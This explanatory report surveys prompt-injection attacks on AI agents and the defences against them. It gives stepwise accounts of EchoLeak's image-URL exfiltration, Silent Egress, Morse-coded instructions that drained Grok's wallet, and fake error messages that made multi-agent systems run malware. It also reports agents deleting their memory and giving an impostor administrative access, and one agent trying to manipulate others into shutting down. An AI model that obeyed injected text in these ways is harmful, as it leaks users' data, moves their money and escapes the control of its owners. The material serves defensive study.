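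Of the 9,215 trials that produced a verdict, 22.9 percent counted as successful attacks. The rate depended mainly on the model. It was 0.4 percent for Claude Fable 5, 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 49.7 percent for Amazon Nova Pro. For most of the frameworks it was between 23 and 26 percent, and none of them checked the descriptions.

The successes vary in how much harm they demonstrate:

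| Strongest evidence | Successful trials | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The secret arrived at the researchers' web server | 255 | 12.1% |
| A request arrived, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The agent made a call the attacker wanted, but nothing arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% |

Confirmed theft therefore occurred in 2.8 percent of all scored trials. That figure probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 of the trials in the last row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server itself, which the researchers had built to record the call and send nothing further. A real attacker would already have received whatever the call's arguments contained.

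The most successful category was "parameter binding", which the paper classifies as argument injection, a standard software weakness. It worked in 51.9 percent of trials, compared with 27.2 percent for the large group of direct attacks through descriptions. The higher rate may reflect one well-made attack, because the category has only 208 scored trials, about the number that a single scenario produces across every framework and model. It therefore doesn't establish that models are more vulnerable to attacks on the arguments of a call than to attacks on the choice of call.

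Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only 10 trials, but in 4 of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the call. The low failure rates for the newest Claude models may partly reflect exposure to similar attacks in training, since the scenarios came from published techniques. An attacker who adapted to a particular model might succeed more often.

### When displaying the answer is the action

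In the third kind of relay, the model doesn't have to call a tool. Its ordinary answer goes to a program that treats part of the text as a command. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security discovered. Copilot could read an employee's email, files and chats, but Reddy and Gujral point out in *EchoLeak* (2025) that it could not send email itself. The attack used the display of Copilot's answer to get the data out.

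Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker sent an employee a long email laid out like a staff handbook, with the same instructions under each of many headings. Copilot searches for material related to the user's question, so the range of headings made it likely that some ordinary question would bring up the email.
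2. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let the email through. It never mentioned an AI, and its instructions appeared to address the employee.
3. When the employee asked a related question, the instructions made Copilot find the most sensitive information in its context window and add it to the end of a web address. Copilot included this address in its answer as the source of an image.
4. Copilot normally removed links to outside websites, but it missed a format in which the address appears on a separate line from the link.
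5. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. A security rule allowed images only from approved domains, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the list. That service contacted the attacker's server, which received the information as part of the address.

The browser was the listener here. It could not detect that the image address came from an email, and it treated the answer as coming from Copilot. At most, the employee might have seen a broken image. The email also included an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, so that Copilot would not cite it as a source.

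Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or a link. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email, but the attacker could make this likely. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, classes the flaw as command injection and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

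Willison (2025) described EchoLeak, which leaked data through a web address, as an extended variant of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products. Unlike the earlier attacks, it got past several recommended safeguards in a widely used product.

Some MCP servers pass an argument written by the model to the computer's command line without checking it properly, so an attacker's text can run as a command. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) tested whether agents would pass on such text. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 56.6 percent of trials. Making the agent reconsider each call before running it reduced the success rate to 2.2 percent, and adding a description of the particular risk reduced it to 0.04 percent.

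Kaspersky's *New types of attacks on AI-powered assistants and chatbots* describes a related problem with databases. The standard protection against SQL injection doesn't help when the model writes the whole query, because the attacker can then influence the commands the database is supposed to run.

### Leaks behind a harmless answer

EchoLeak left a trace in the answer, but an agent that can make web requests directly can leak data without showing it in the answer. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model run locally.

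In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The agent's software fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the context window, which also held a secret key. The page contained an instruction to "verify connectivity" by requesting an address that included the key. The researchers varied three things: which of four places on the page contained the instruction, whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and whether the agent was told to send the key whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

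The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1 percent. In 95 percent of those runs, the user saw a harmless answer. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted that server, so the planted instruction caused the contact.

When the instruction asked for the whole key at once, the agent contacted the server in 99 percent of runs, and the first request contained sensitive data in 96.7 percent. When it asked for the key in pieces, those figures fell to 77 and 26.3 percent. Splitting the key makes each request look more innocent but gives a small model more chances to make a mistake. The overall figure of 88.1 percent counts every run in which the agent contacted the server, whether or not the attacker obtained a usable key.

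These conditions favoured the attacker because the model could see the key, the system prompt contained little beyond the format for tool calls, and the model was small. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. Shaikh and Montaruli's results only partly support this. Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor (43.7 against 21.6 percent), but the newest Claude models did far better than the older ones. The study's firmest result is that checking the visible answer would have missed nearly all the successful attacks.

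ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, a commercial product, had the same weakness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on the agent when it had access to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address containing it. The discoverers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the security software on their employer's computers might have no record of it.

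### What ordinary checks miss

In the payment branch, a schema can check the length of the account number, but the outsider's number will have the right length. A permission check will pass because the assistant is allowed to pay invoices. Shaikh and Montaruli found the same gap in existing frameworks. Pydantic AI checks the types of a tool's arguments but not what the text means. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, but the confirmation covers only the action, not where the idea for it came from.

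A confirmation would help more if it showed the full arguments, which Cursor's dialog did not. Even then, the bookkeeper would have to know the supplier's old account number to notice the change.

Checking the tools in advance has limits too. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, usually because one tool's description legitimately mentioned another tool. If the software stored a fingerprint of each description and compared them every time the list changed, it would detect later changes, including the one Deadbugz made after three calls, but not a description that was malicious from the start.

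Tools that look safe separately can also be dangerous together. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) analysed 90,200 tools from 10,121 MCP servers. It tested a sample of 150 reported problems in an isolated environment and confirmed 124. In one case, an agent could browse to a page, click a button and upload a private file. A reviewer might reasonably approve each step, since a browser tool needs all of them.

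Checking a value against an independent record works better. Lan and colleagues tested several defences 30 times each. When they marked the web page as untrusted, the agent still contacted the attacker every time, and a warning in the system prompt only reduced this to 66.7 percent of runs. A list of approved domains blocked every attempt, because the attacker's domain was not on it and the check did not depend on the model. A firm could likewise allow payments only to accounts already on file. The outsider would first have to get the file changed, perhaps by giving the bookkeeper a false summary.

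A list only works if its entries are safe, though. Copilot's browser rule used a list, and EchoLeak got past it through an approved Microsoft service. A list also can't help with a supplier's first invoice, when the firm has no account on file and the email may be the only source for the account number. Software could still treat that number as untrusted if it kept a label recording that it came from an email, but the payment request carries no such label.

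## When the listener is another app or agent

In the third branch of the invoice case, the bookkeeper's assistant can't approve a large payment itself, so it sends a note to the finance agent. Suppose the outsider's email mentions that the bookkeeper confirmed the new bank details by phone on Tuesday. There was no such call, but the claim can still travel through the firm:

| Where the claim appears | What it states | Apparent speaker |
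|---|---|---|
| The email | Your bookkeeper confirmed our new account on Tuesday | The supplier |
| The assistant's note | The bookkeeper confirmed the new account on Tuesday | The assistant |
| The finance agent's ledger | New account, approved by the bookkeeper | The firm's own records |

The claim hardly changes, but each reader has more reason to believe it than the one before. The finance agent never sees the email, and the assistant has dropped the wording that attributed the claim to the supplier. *Silence Is Endorsement* tested this same loss. The vendors' rules that deny sub-agents the authority to issue commands don't help, because the note contains only information, which the finance agent is supposed to use.

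### A false error message

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) used this kind of trust to run an attacker's program on a user's computer. A multi-agent system divides a job among several agents. One might browse the web, another open files and a third run code. In most of the systems they tested, an agent called the orchestrator reads the others' reports and decides which agent acts next. It relies heavily on status messages, such as a report that a step has failed.

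In the simplest version of the attack, the user asks to see a file that contains a fake error message followed by malicious code. According to the message, the file can be opened only by running it as a program. The file agent passes this text on, and the orchestrator mistakes it for the file agent's own report of a failed attempt to open the file. The orchestrator then tells the code agent to run the file. The attacker has changed the system's control flow, because the user asked only to read the file.

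The researchers tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) in five configurations, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. In the main test, the user asked the system to visit a web page designed to make it download and run a program that would give the attacker remote control. The paper reports average success rates of 45 to 64 percent, depending on the configuration. Averaging its rates for individual models gives about 49 to 77 percent, so the reported range is only approximate. Older prompt injection templates worked at most 1 percent of the time.

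When the user asked GPT-4o directly for this kind of remote connection, it refused 72 percent of the time and never ran the code. When the request came through the web page, systems built on GPT-4o ran the code 58 to 90 percent of the time.

Warnings also got lost between agents. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run the program. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program. The file agent wrote one instead and added a comment saying that nobody should execute it, but another agent did.

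These rates come from 2024 models, so they are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison with older templates varies the attack's wording but not the number of agents, so it can't show how much trust the text gained by passing through a second agent. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same fake error to a single agent that had all the tools.

### Apps that share one conversation

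Since October 2025, other companies have been able to offer apps inside ChatGPT. A user can ask one app for a flight and then ask ChatGPT to add the departure to a calendar in another app. ChatGPT can do this because everything the apps return goes into the same context window. Although the apps can't call each other's tools, the model can call all of them, which makes it a confused deputy if one app misleads it about what to request from another.

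*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) calls this attack cross-app context poisoning and defines it by three properties. The planted text stays in the conversation and can affect later turns. Its effect appears through a different app from the one that planted it. The malicious app delivers the text through functions that ChatGPT provides to every connected app.

The main function is `sendFollowUpMessage`, which lets an app post a message for the model to answer. For example, a language-learning app uses it after a quiz to request a practice sentence. On 4 May 2026, 75 of the 888 apps in OpenAI's directory used the function, so removing it would break legitimate products.

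For their tests, the researchers wrote a malicious app that finds tourist attractions and a harmless one that finds hotels. They connected both to their own accounts and never published them. The attack has two versions:

- **Conditional:** The user asks for viewpoints near Tokyo. The attractions app returns a proper list but also posts a message claiming that the user really needs hotels in Osaka. The message tells the model to reply with nothing but a short pleasantry. When the user later asks for hotels, the model calls the hotel app with Osaka as the location.
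- **Imperative:** The posted message tells the model to call the hotel app immediately, although the user hasn't asked for a hotel.

In the conditional version, the hotel app receives a valid request and answers it correctly. A user who notices the wrong city will probably blame the hotel app or assume ChatGPT made a mistake.

Both versions worked on all six models tested, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking. Wang and colleagues ran several conversations for each combination but don't report the number of trials or the success rates, so their results don't show how reliably an attacker could exploit these models.

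The researchers had to change the wording for one model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, because it received the app's messages with the *user* label. They wrote the false information in the first person, as if the user were correcting an earlier request.

The researchers also found two settings that OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention. One gives an app's message the priority of a system instruction, and the other hides it from the user. The basic attack doesn't need either, and a scan of 806 scripts from published apps found no use of either. The paper is inconsistent about how visible the message is without the second setting. A table lists it as visible in the chat, but in the worked example the pleasantry is the only trace. This matters because a user who saw the full message could spot the switch to Osaka.

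The researchers looked for other ways to get an app's text into a conversation with GPT-5.5 Thinking. Tool descriptions worked on this model too, as did an undocumented function that places a quotation above the user's message box. The box shows only the beginning of a long quotation, but pressing send submits all of it. Structured data returned by a tool also reached the model, but every attack they tried that way failed. The route therefore seems to affect whether the model obeys the app's text, although this is weak evidence without trial counts.

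Wang and colleagues reported the function and its hidden settings to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI classed the report as out of scope because its reward programme treated prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. In May, every connected app could still use the function and its hidden settings.

OpenAI's position is easier to defend for the shared conversation than for the settings. Letting the model combine information from several apps is the point of the product, and any app that returns text has some influence over the model. But ordinary code decides whether to accept a third party's request for system priority, so OpenAI could refuse such requests without changing the model. Reviewing apps before publication doesn't solve the problem, because an approved app can still fetch the text of its messages from its own server.

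### A stranger's words from a trusted account

A malicious ChatGPT app needs the user to connect it first. But an outsider could exploit a flaw that Pillar Security found in a Google project just by proposing a code change.

Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, describes a flaw in the automation of the public GitHub repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a library for building agents. The library was not at fault. One agent sorted proposed changes from the public and could read, label and comment on them. A second agent had more access and was supposed to start only when a trusted person posted a comment beginning with the agent's name. The software enforced this by checking the status of the commenter's account. But the first agent commented from an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so its comments passed the check.

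Lisichkin tried the attack on a copy of the setup. The first agent ignored the early attempts because its instructions were to follow the project's contribution guidelines. Lisichkin then submitted a proposal that met those guidelines and described a handover to the second agent as a routine step. The first agent posted the comment containing the attacker's request, and the second agent started up and carried out the request.

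The second agent had an access token that could edit comments and post reviews. With it, an attacker could change a maintainer's comment into a request for an automated review, then post an approval as the review bot. A maintainer looking at a malicious proposal would see a review exchange that never happened.

Within days, Google added another pair of agents with the same weakness. The first analysed every new issue (a public bug report or request), and a comment from its trusted account could start the second, which wrote fixes. The second agent's environment contained credentials for the bot's account and for a Google Cloud service. A weak filter on that agent's commands let an attacker run arbitrary code and steal the credentials.

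Google tightened the repository's security after the first report but paid no reward, because a maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious change. It removed the second pair of agents and confirmed that fix on 21 July 2026, adding that code goes through another internal review before it reaches Google's codebase. These reviews reduce the risk of malicious code getting in, but they wouldn't have protected the stolen credentials.

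Pillar calls this the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a production system. A similar weakness had cost money a month earlier. Bankrbot, a cryptocurrency bot on X, gives a wallet to every account that interacts with it, including the account of xAI's chatbot Grok. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, according to a Bankr statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

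On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values the tokens at roughly $155,000 to $200,000 and reconstructs the attack from posts on X. The attacker wrote a payment request in Morse code, and Grok decoded it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot then treated the reply as an instruction from the wallet's owner. The attacker had also given the wallet a membership token that unlocked larger transfers.

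The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, and Bankr confirmed that a prompt injection had made Grok issue the instruction. But the attacker's original post has been deleted, so the Morse code and its exact wording come from secondhand accounts.

In March 2025, according to Bankless, a user had already gotten Grok to send about 4 ETH from the same wallet, and Bankr stopped responding to Grok. Bankr's developer said a later rewrite of the bot had left out this block. About 80 percent of the money taken in the 2026 attack was returned. A group representing DRB holders says the attacker offered to return it only after they had obtained his personal details.

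### When a display name stands for a person

The Google and Grok attacks used genuine accounts. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can also mistake one person for another. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents that had email, file storage, a command line and accounts on the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris.

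Discord users can change their display names, but each account has a fixed ID. When another researcher asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, Ash refused and referred the researcher to Chris. The researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash detected that the account ID had not changed and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation or its own suspicions from there, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. It began preparing to shut down the system and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. It also accepted a new name and gave the impostor administrative access.

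Ash was able to use IDs in the first channel, where it could compare the supposed Chris with someone it had just refused. In the new channel it had no record of which ID belonged to the real Chris, so it relied on the name and the tone of the messages. Senders choose their own display names, so a name proves no more than a written claim to be the owner.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's standing instructions. Having ordinary software compare the IDs before allowing a privileged command would be safer still, because a persuasive message can't change the result. Either method requires a stable ID, which an agent working across several services may not have. The experiment shows only that the attack is possible. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before this one succeeded.

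After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to reach other people through Ash. Posing as Chris, the researcher accused a named person of planning violence and told Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed the warning to all its contacts, and within minutes other participants were asking about it.

An outsider could also reach other agents through Ash without impersonating anyone. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash followed these rules, removed people from the server, and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Without being asked, it also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, and explained the document's purpose. By contrast, when a researcher tried to make an agent broadcast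 an encoded message with instructions for other agents, the agent decoded the message and refused.

Agents can also reassure each other on poor grounds. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and warning that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents rightly rejected the story. But they checked it by asking over Discord whether Andy still controlled the account, and took "yes" as proof, even though an impostor would have given the same answer. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as support, although both were relying on the same Discord account.

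The finance agent could make this mistake too. If it asked the assistant whether the bookkeeper had approved the new account, the assistant might read the email again and say yes. The finance agent would then have two messages based on the same email.

### What a signature proves

An obvious remedy is to make agents prove who they are with digital signatures. The sender signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. If Ash had accepted only commands signed with Chris's key, the false Chris would have failed in every channel. Signed notes would also stop an outsider from writing to the finance agent under the assistant's name.

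But in the invoice case, the assistant did write the note and would sign it with its own key, so the signature would be valid. Similarly, Grok's reply came from Grok's account, and the comment that started Google's second agent came from a real collaborator's account. In each case, the receiving software identified the sender correctly, and better proof of identity would only have confirmed that. The software wrongly treated the sender as the author of the request.

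An attacker may also run an agent that has a valid identity. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025 with an attack it calls agent session smuggling. The attack used Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different organisations hold a conversation over several messages. A user asked a financial assistant for market news, and the assistant passed the request to a research agent the attacker controlled.

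Before delivering the news, the research agent sent the financial assistant extra messages. In one demonstration, it asked a series of harmless-looking questions until the assistant revealed its instructions, its list of tools and its conversation with the user. In the other, it presented a share purchase as part of processing the request, and the assistant bought ten shares without the user's consent. The researchers could see these exchanges in a developer's interface, but an ordinary user would probably see only the news summary.

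Unit 42 gives no success rates, had not seen criminals use the attack, and found no flaw in A2A itself. It recommends signed "agent cards", which state an agent's identity and abilities, but acknowledges that they don't prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent. The cards help investigators find out afterwards which agent sent what.

A signature is more useful when it comes from the person whose decision matters. The bookkeeper could sign an approval that names the invoice, the amount and the account number, using a key that the assistant can't access. Software at the finance agent's end would check this approval and ignore any claims about it in the note. The agents could not produce the bookkeeper's signature, no matter how many of them repeated the outsider's sentence.

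This works for approvals because one known person has the right to give them. Much of what agents tell each other has no such person to vouch for it. For example, a report that recommends a supplier may draw on ten web pages. The receiving agent would need to know where each part came from, and multi-agent versions of CaMeL, a design that tracks the origin of each value, try to solve this problem. The bookkeeper's signature is also limited, since the bookkeeper may sign only because the assistant reported that the new bank details had passed a check.

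## System designs that keep outside text from steering actions

The assistant's software could help the bookkeeper spot a wrong account number by recording where the number came from. Since 2023, researchers have designed agents that keep such records and check them before acting. The researchers assume that outsiders will sometimes mislead the model, and they limit what an outsider gains by doing so.

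### Why designers don't rely on the model's resistance

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for that assumption. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests, which mostly used fixed lists of attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, usually with a program that wrote a text, scored how well it worked and used the score to write a better one. They got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. They also ran a competition with over 500 human attackers. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded on every task.

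Training and filters both failed against adapted attacks. Developers can train a model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them. Against one model trained this way, MetaSecAlign, the standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2 percent of the time, but the adapted ones succeeded 96 percent of the time. Developers can also add a filter, usually a small classifier that rejects suspicious text. The adapted attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90 percent of the time, and past the fourth 71 percent of the time. Many of the successful texts read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also reject a lot of legitimate email.

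Unlike someone emailing a firm, these attackers could try as often as they liked, and in the filter tests they saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues allowed this because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break a defence, however much effort it took.

Newer models resist attacks better, but how much better depends on the test. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 fixed attacks on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. Repeated attempts raise the success rate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* quotes Anthropic's figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent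 with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99 percent of the time, so some targets seem much harder to attack than others.

A conversation gives the attacker more chances still. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, had a language model pose as someone the user might trust and message the user's agent over many turns. The attack succeeded if the agent sent money or gave away sensitive information. They ran 160 tasks in Chinese, first with persuasion alone and then with injected commands added to the messages:

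| Model | Persuasion alone | With injected commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was harder to fool when the attack included injected commands, perhaps because the commands revealed the attack. A scammer would fool that model more often by leaving them out, which suggests that learning to spot injections doesn't teach a model to spot fraud.

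### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads outside text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stores the outside text under names such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the names.

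If the bookkeeper asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request and tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and reports that $VAR1 is ready, without showing its contents.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
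5. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2, and the bookkeeper sees the summary.

A command in the email can mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't make payments. The privileged model, which can, never sees the command and so can't mistake it for the bookkeeper's. Willison allowed one exception, in which the controller passes the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model after checking that it belongs to a fixed list of categories.

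Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. Users can also paste in outside text themselves.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw, which *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps. But the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker. The payment branch of the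 invoice case fails in the same way.

### Following an account number through CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers' own design, CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), keeps the two models and adds trust labels. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program and sends outside text to the quarantined model when the plan requires it.

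The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so an address extracted from an email still counts as coming from the email. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy written for that tool.

When the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice, the plan might be:

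```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
details = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account, amount and invoice number", email)
pay(account=details.account, amount=details.amount, invoice=details.number)
```

The labels then develop like this:

| Step | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "supplier" | The bookkeeper |
| Line 1 | `email` | Outside |
| Line 2 | `details`, including the account number | Outside, because it derives from `email` |
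| Line 3 | `account`, as an argument of `pay` | Outside |

Suppose the firm's policy allows a payment only to an account number from the bookkeeper's request or the firm's supplier file. The first two lines run normally. At the third, the interpreter detects that the account number came from an outside source and stops before contacting the payment service. It can then prompt the bookkeeper to approve the number.

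The outsider can't change this by rewording the email, because the interpreter works out the label from the plan. The interpreter would also stop an honest supplier who had changed banks, because the label records only where the number came from, not whether it's right.

A better plan would take the account number from the supplier file and only the amount and invoice number from the email. The payment would then go to the right account, but the outsider could still inflate the amount unless another policy compared it with the purchase order.

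The other half of the label lists who may read the data, which prevents leaks. If a plan put the firm's payment history into a reply to the supplier, the interpreter would block the reply because the supplier isn't an allowed reader. A false sentence in a summary for the bookkeeper would still get through, because CaMeL's design explicitly leaves text-to-text attacks out of scope.

### What the checks cost

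Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 ordinary tasks and, in its original version, 629 security tests that combine a task with an attacker's goal. The tasks use simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how the planted text appears where an outsider's text naturally would, such as in the body of an email. Code then checks what happened, such as whether any money moved, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgement.

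According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it's meant to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The seven-point loss is modest, but the loss can be much larger where the policies matter most. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its performance on the banking tasks. Without those checks, CaMeL wouldn't help the bookkeeper much, because the fixed plan alone would let the wrong account number through.

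*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design meant to reduce this drawback by not requiring a complete plan in advance. Its main model chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and reads trusted results as they arrive. If a tool returns a less trusted result, FIDES hides it behind a variable name. The main model may read the hidden result, but FIDES then treats its later actions as influenced by untrusted text, and the policies can block them.

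Each FIDES label has an integrity part I, which is trusted or untrusted, and a set R of permitted readers. For anything computed from two values x and y,

I = trusted only if I(x) and I(y) are both trusted, and R = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

With GPT-4o as the model and no policy checks, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and 21 on FIDES. With the checks on, they counted none on either. They had first removed cases that they thought AgentDojo had misjudged, including attacks that changed only text. Since the policies alone stopped the remaining attacks, FIDES has to justify itself by how many tasks it can still complete. These are the completion rates without an attack:

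| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel, where GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41 to 68 percent. Both models are old, so the gap between the rows is more informative than the exact rates.

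The policies behind these figures were also looser than the invoice case requires. Costa and colleagues describe a strict policy that requires every argument of an important action to be trusted, but they say the policies in their AgentDojo test don't check tool arguments. Under those policies, FIDES could pay the outsider. The call would count as trusted because the bookkeeper's request prompted it, and the wrong account number would be passed in a hidden variable.

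### Six simpler patterns

A firm may not need an agent that can do everything. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building narrower ones, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns, two of which are Willison's design and the type of program that CaMeL uses:

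| Pattern | How it works | What an outsider can still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results | The agent can't read an email and respond to it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of actions before reading outside text | Change what goes into an action, such as the body of an email | The agent can't change course |
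| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified | The agent can't freely combine what the documents say |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles outside text only by name | Change the values behind the names | The main model can't react to what it hasn't read |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading outside text | Change values inside the program, unless policies check them | The program must anticipate every case |
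| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query | The reply can't draw on the user's wording |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with invoices. A user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it's an invoice, and the agent then sends the files marked "yes". Instructions hidden in a malicious file can't make the agent send other files to a stranger. They can cause the malicious file itself to be sent to accounting, but a fake invoice would have the same effect.

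This works well for collecting invoices but doesn't help with paying them, because a payment needs an account number as well as a yes or no. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a review of the paper, suggests assuming that anyone who gets text into a model's input controls everything it outputs. By that standard, the first four patterns let the outsider control the account number whenever it comes from the email. The fifth can protect it, but only with labels and a policy like the one in the CaMeL example.

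### Carrying the labels to a second agent

Giving the assistant and the finance agent separate copies of CaMeL isn't enough to protect the firm. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. One searched a database, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator assigned tasks to the other two. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The researchers had planted a command in the database to also email the details to an outside address.

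The first two agents to handle the data behaved correctly. The database agent returned the records, and the orchestrator had them summarised without its privileged model reading them. But the orchestrator then included the summary in a message to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model read the whole message as a trusted request and added the outside email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that some user request can cause it in any hierarchy of two or more agents that has a tool returning untrusted data and lets the agents freely pass results to one another.

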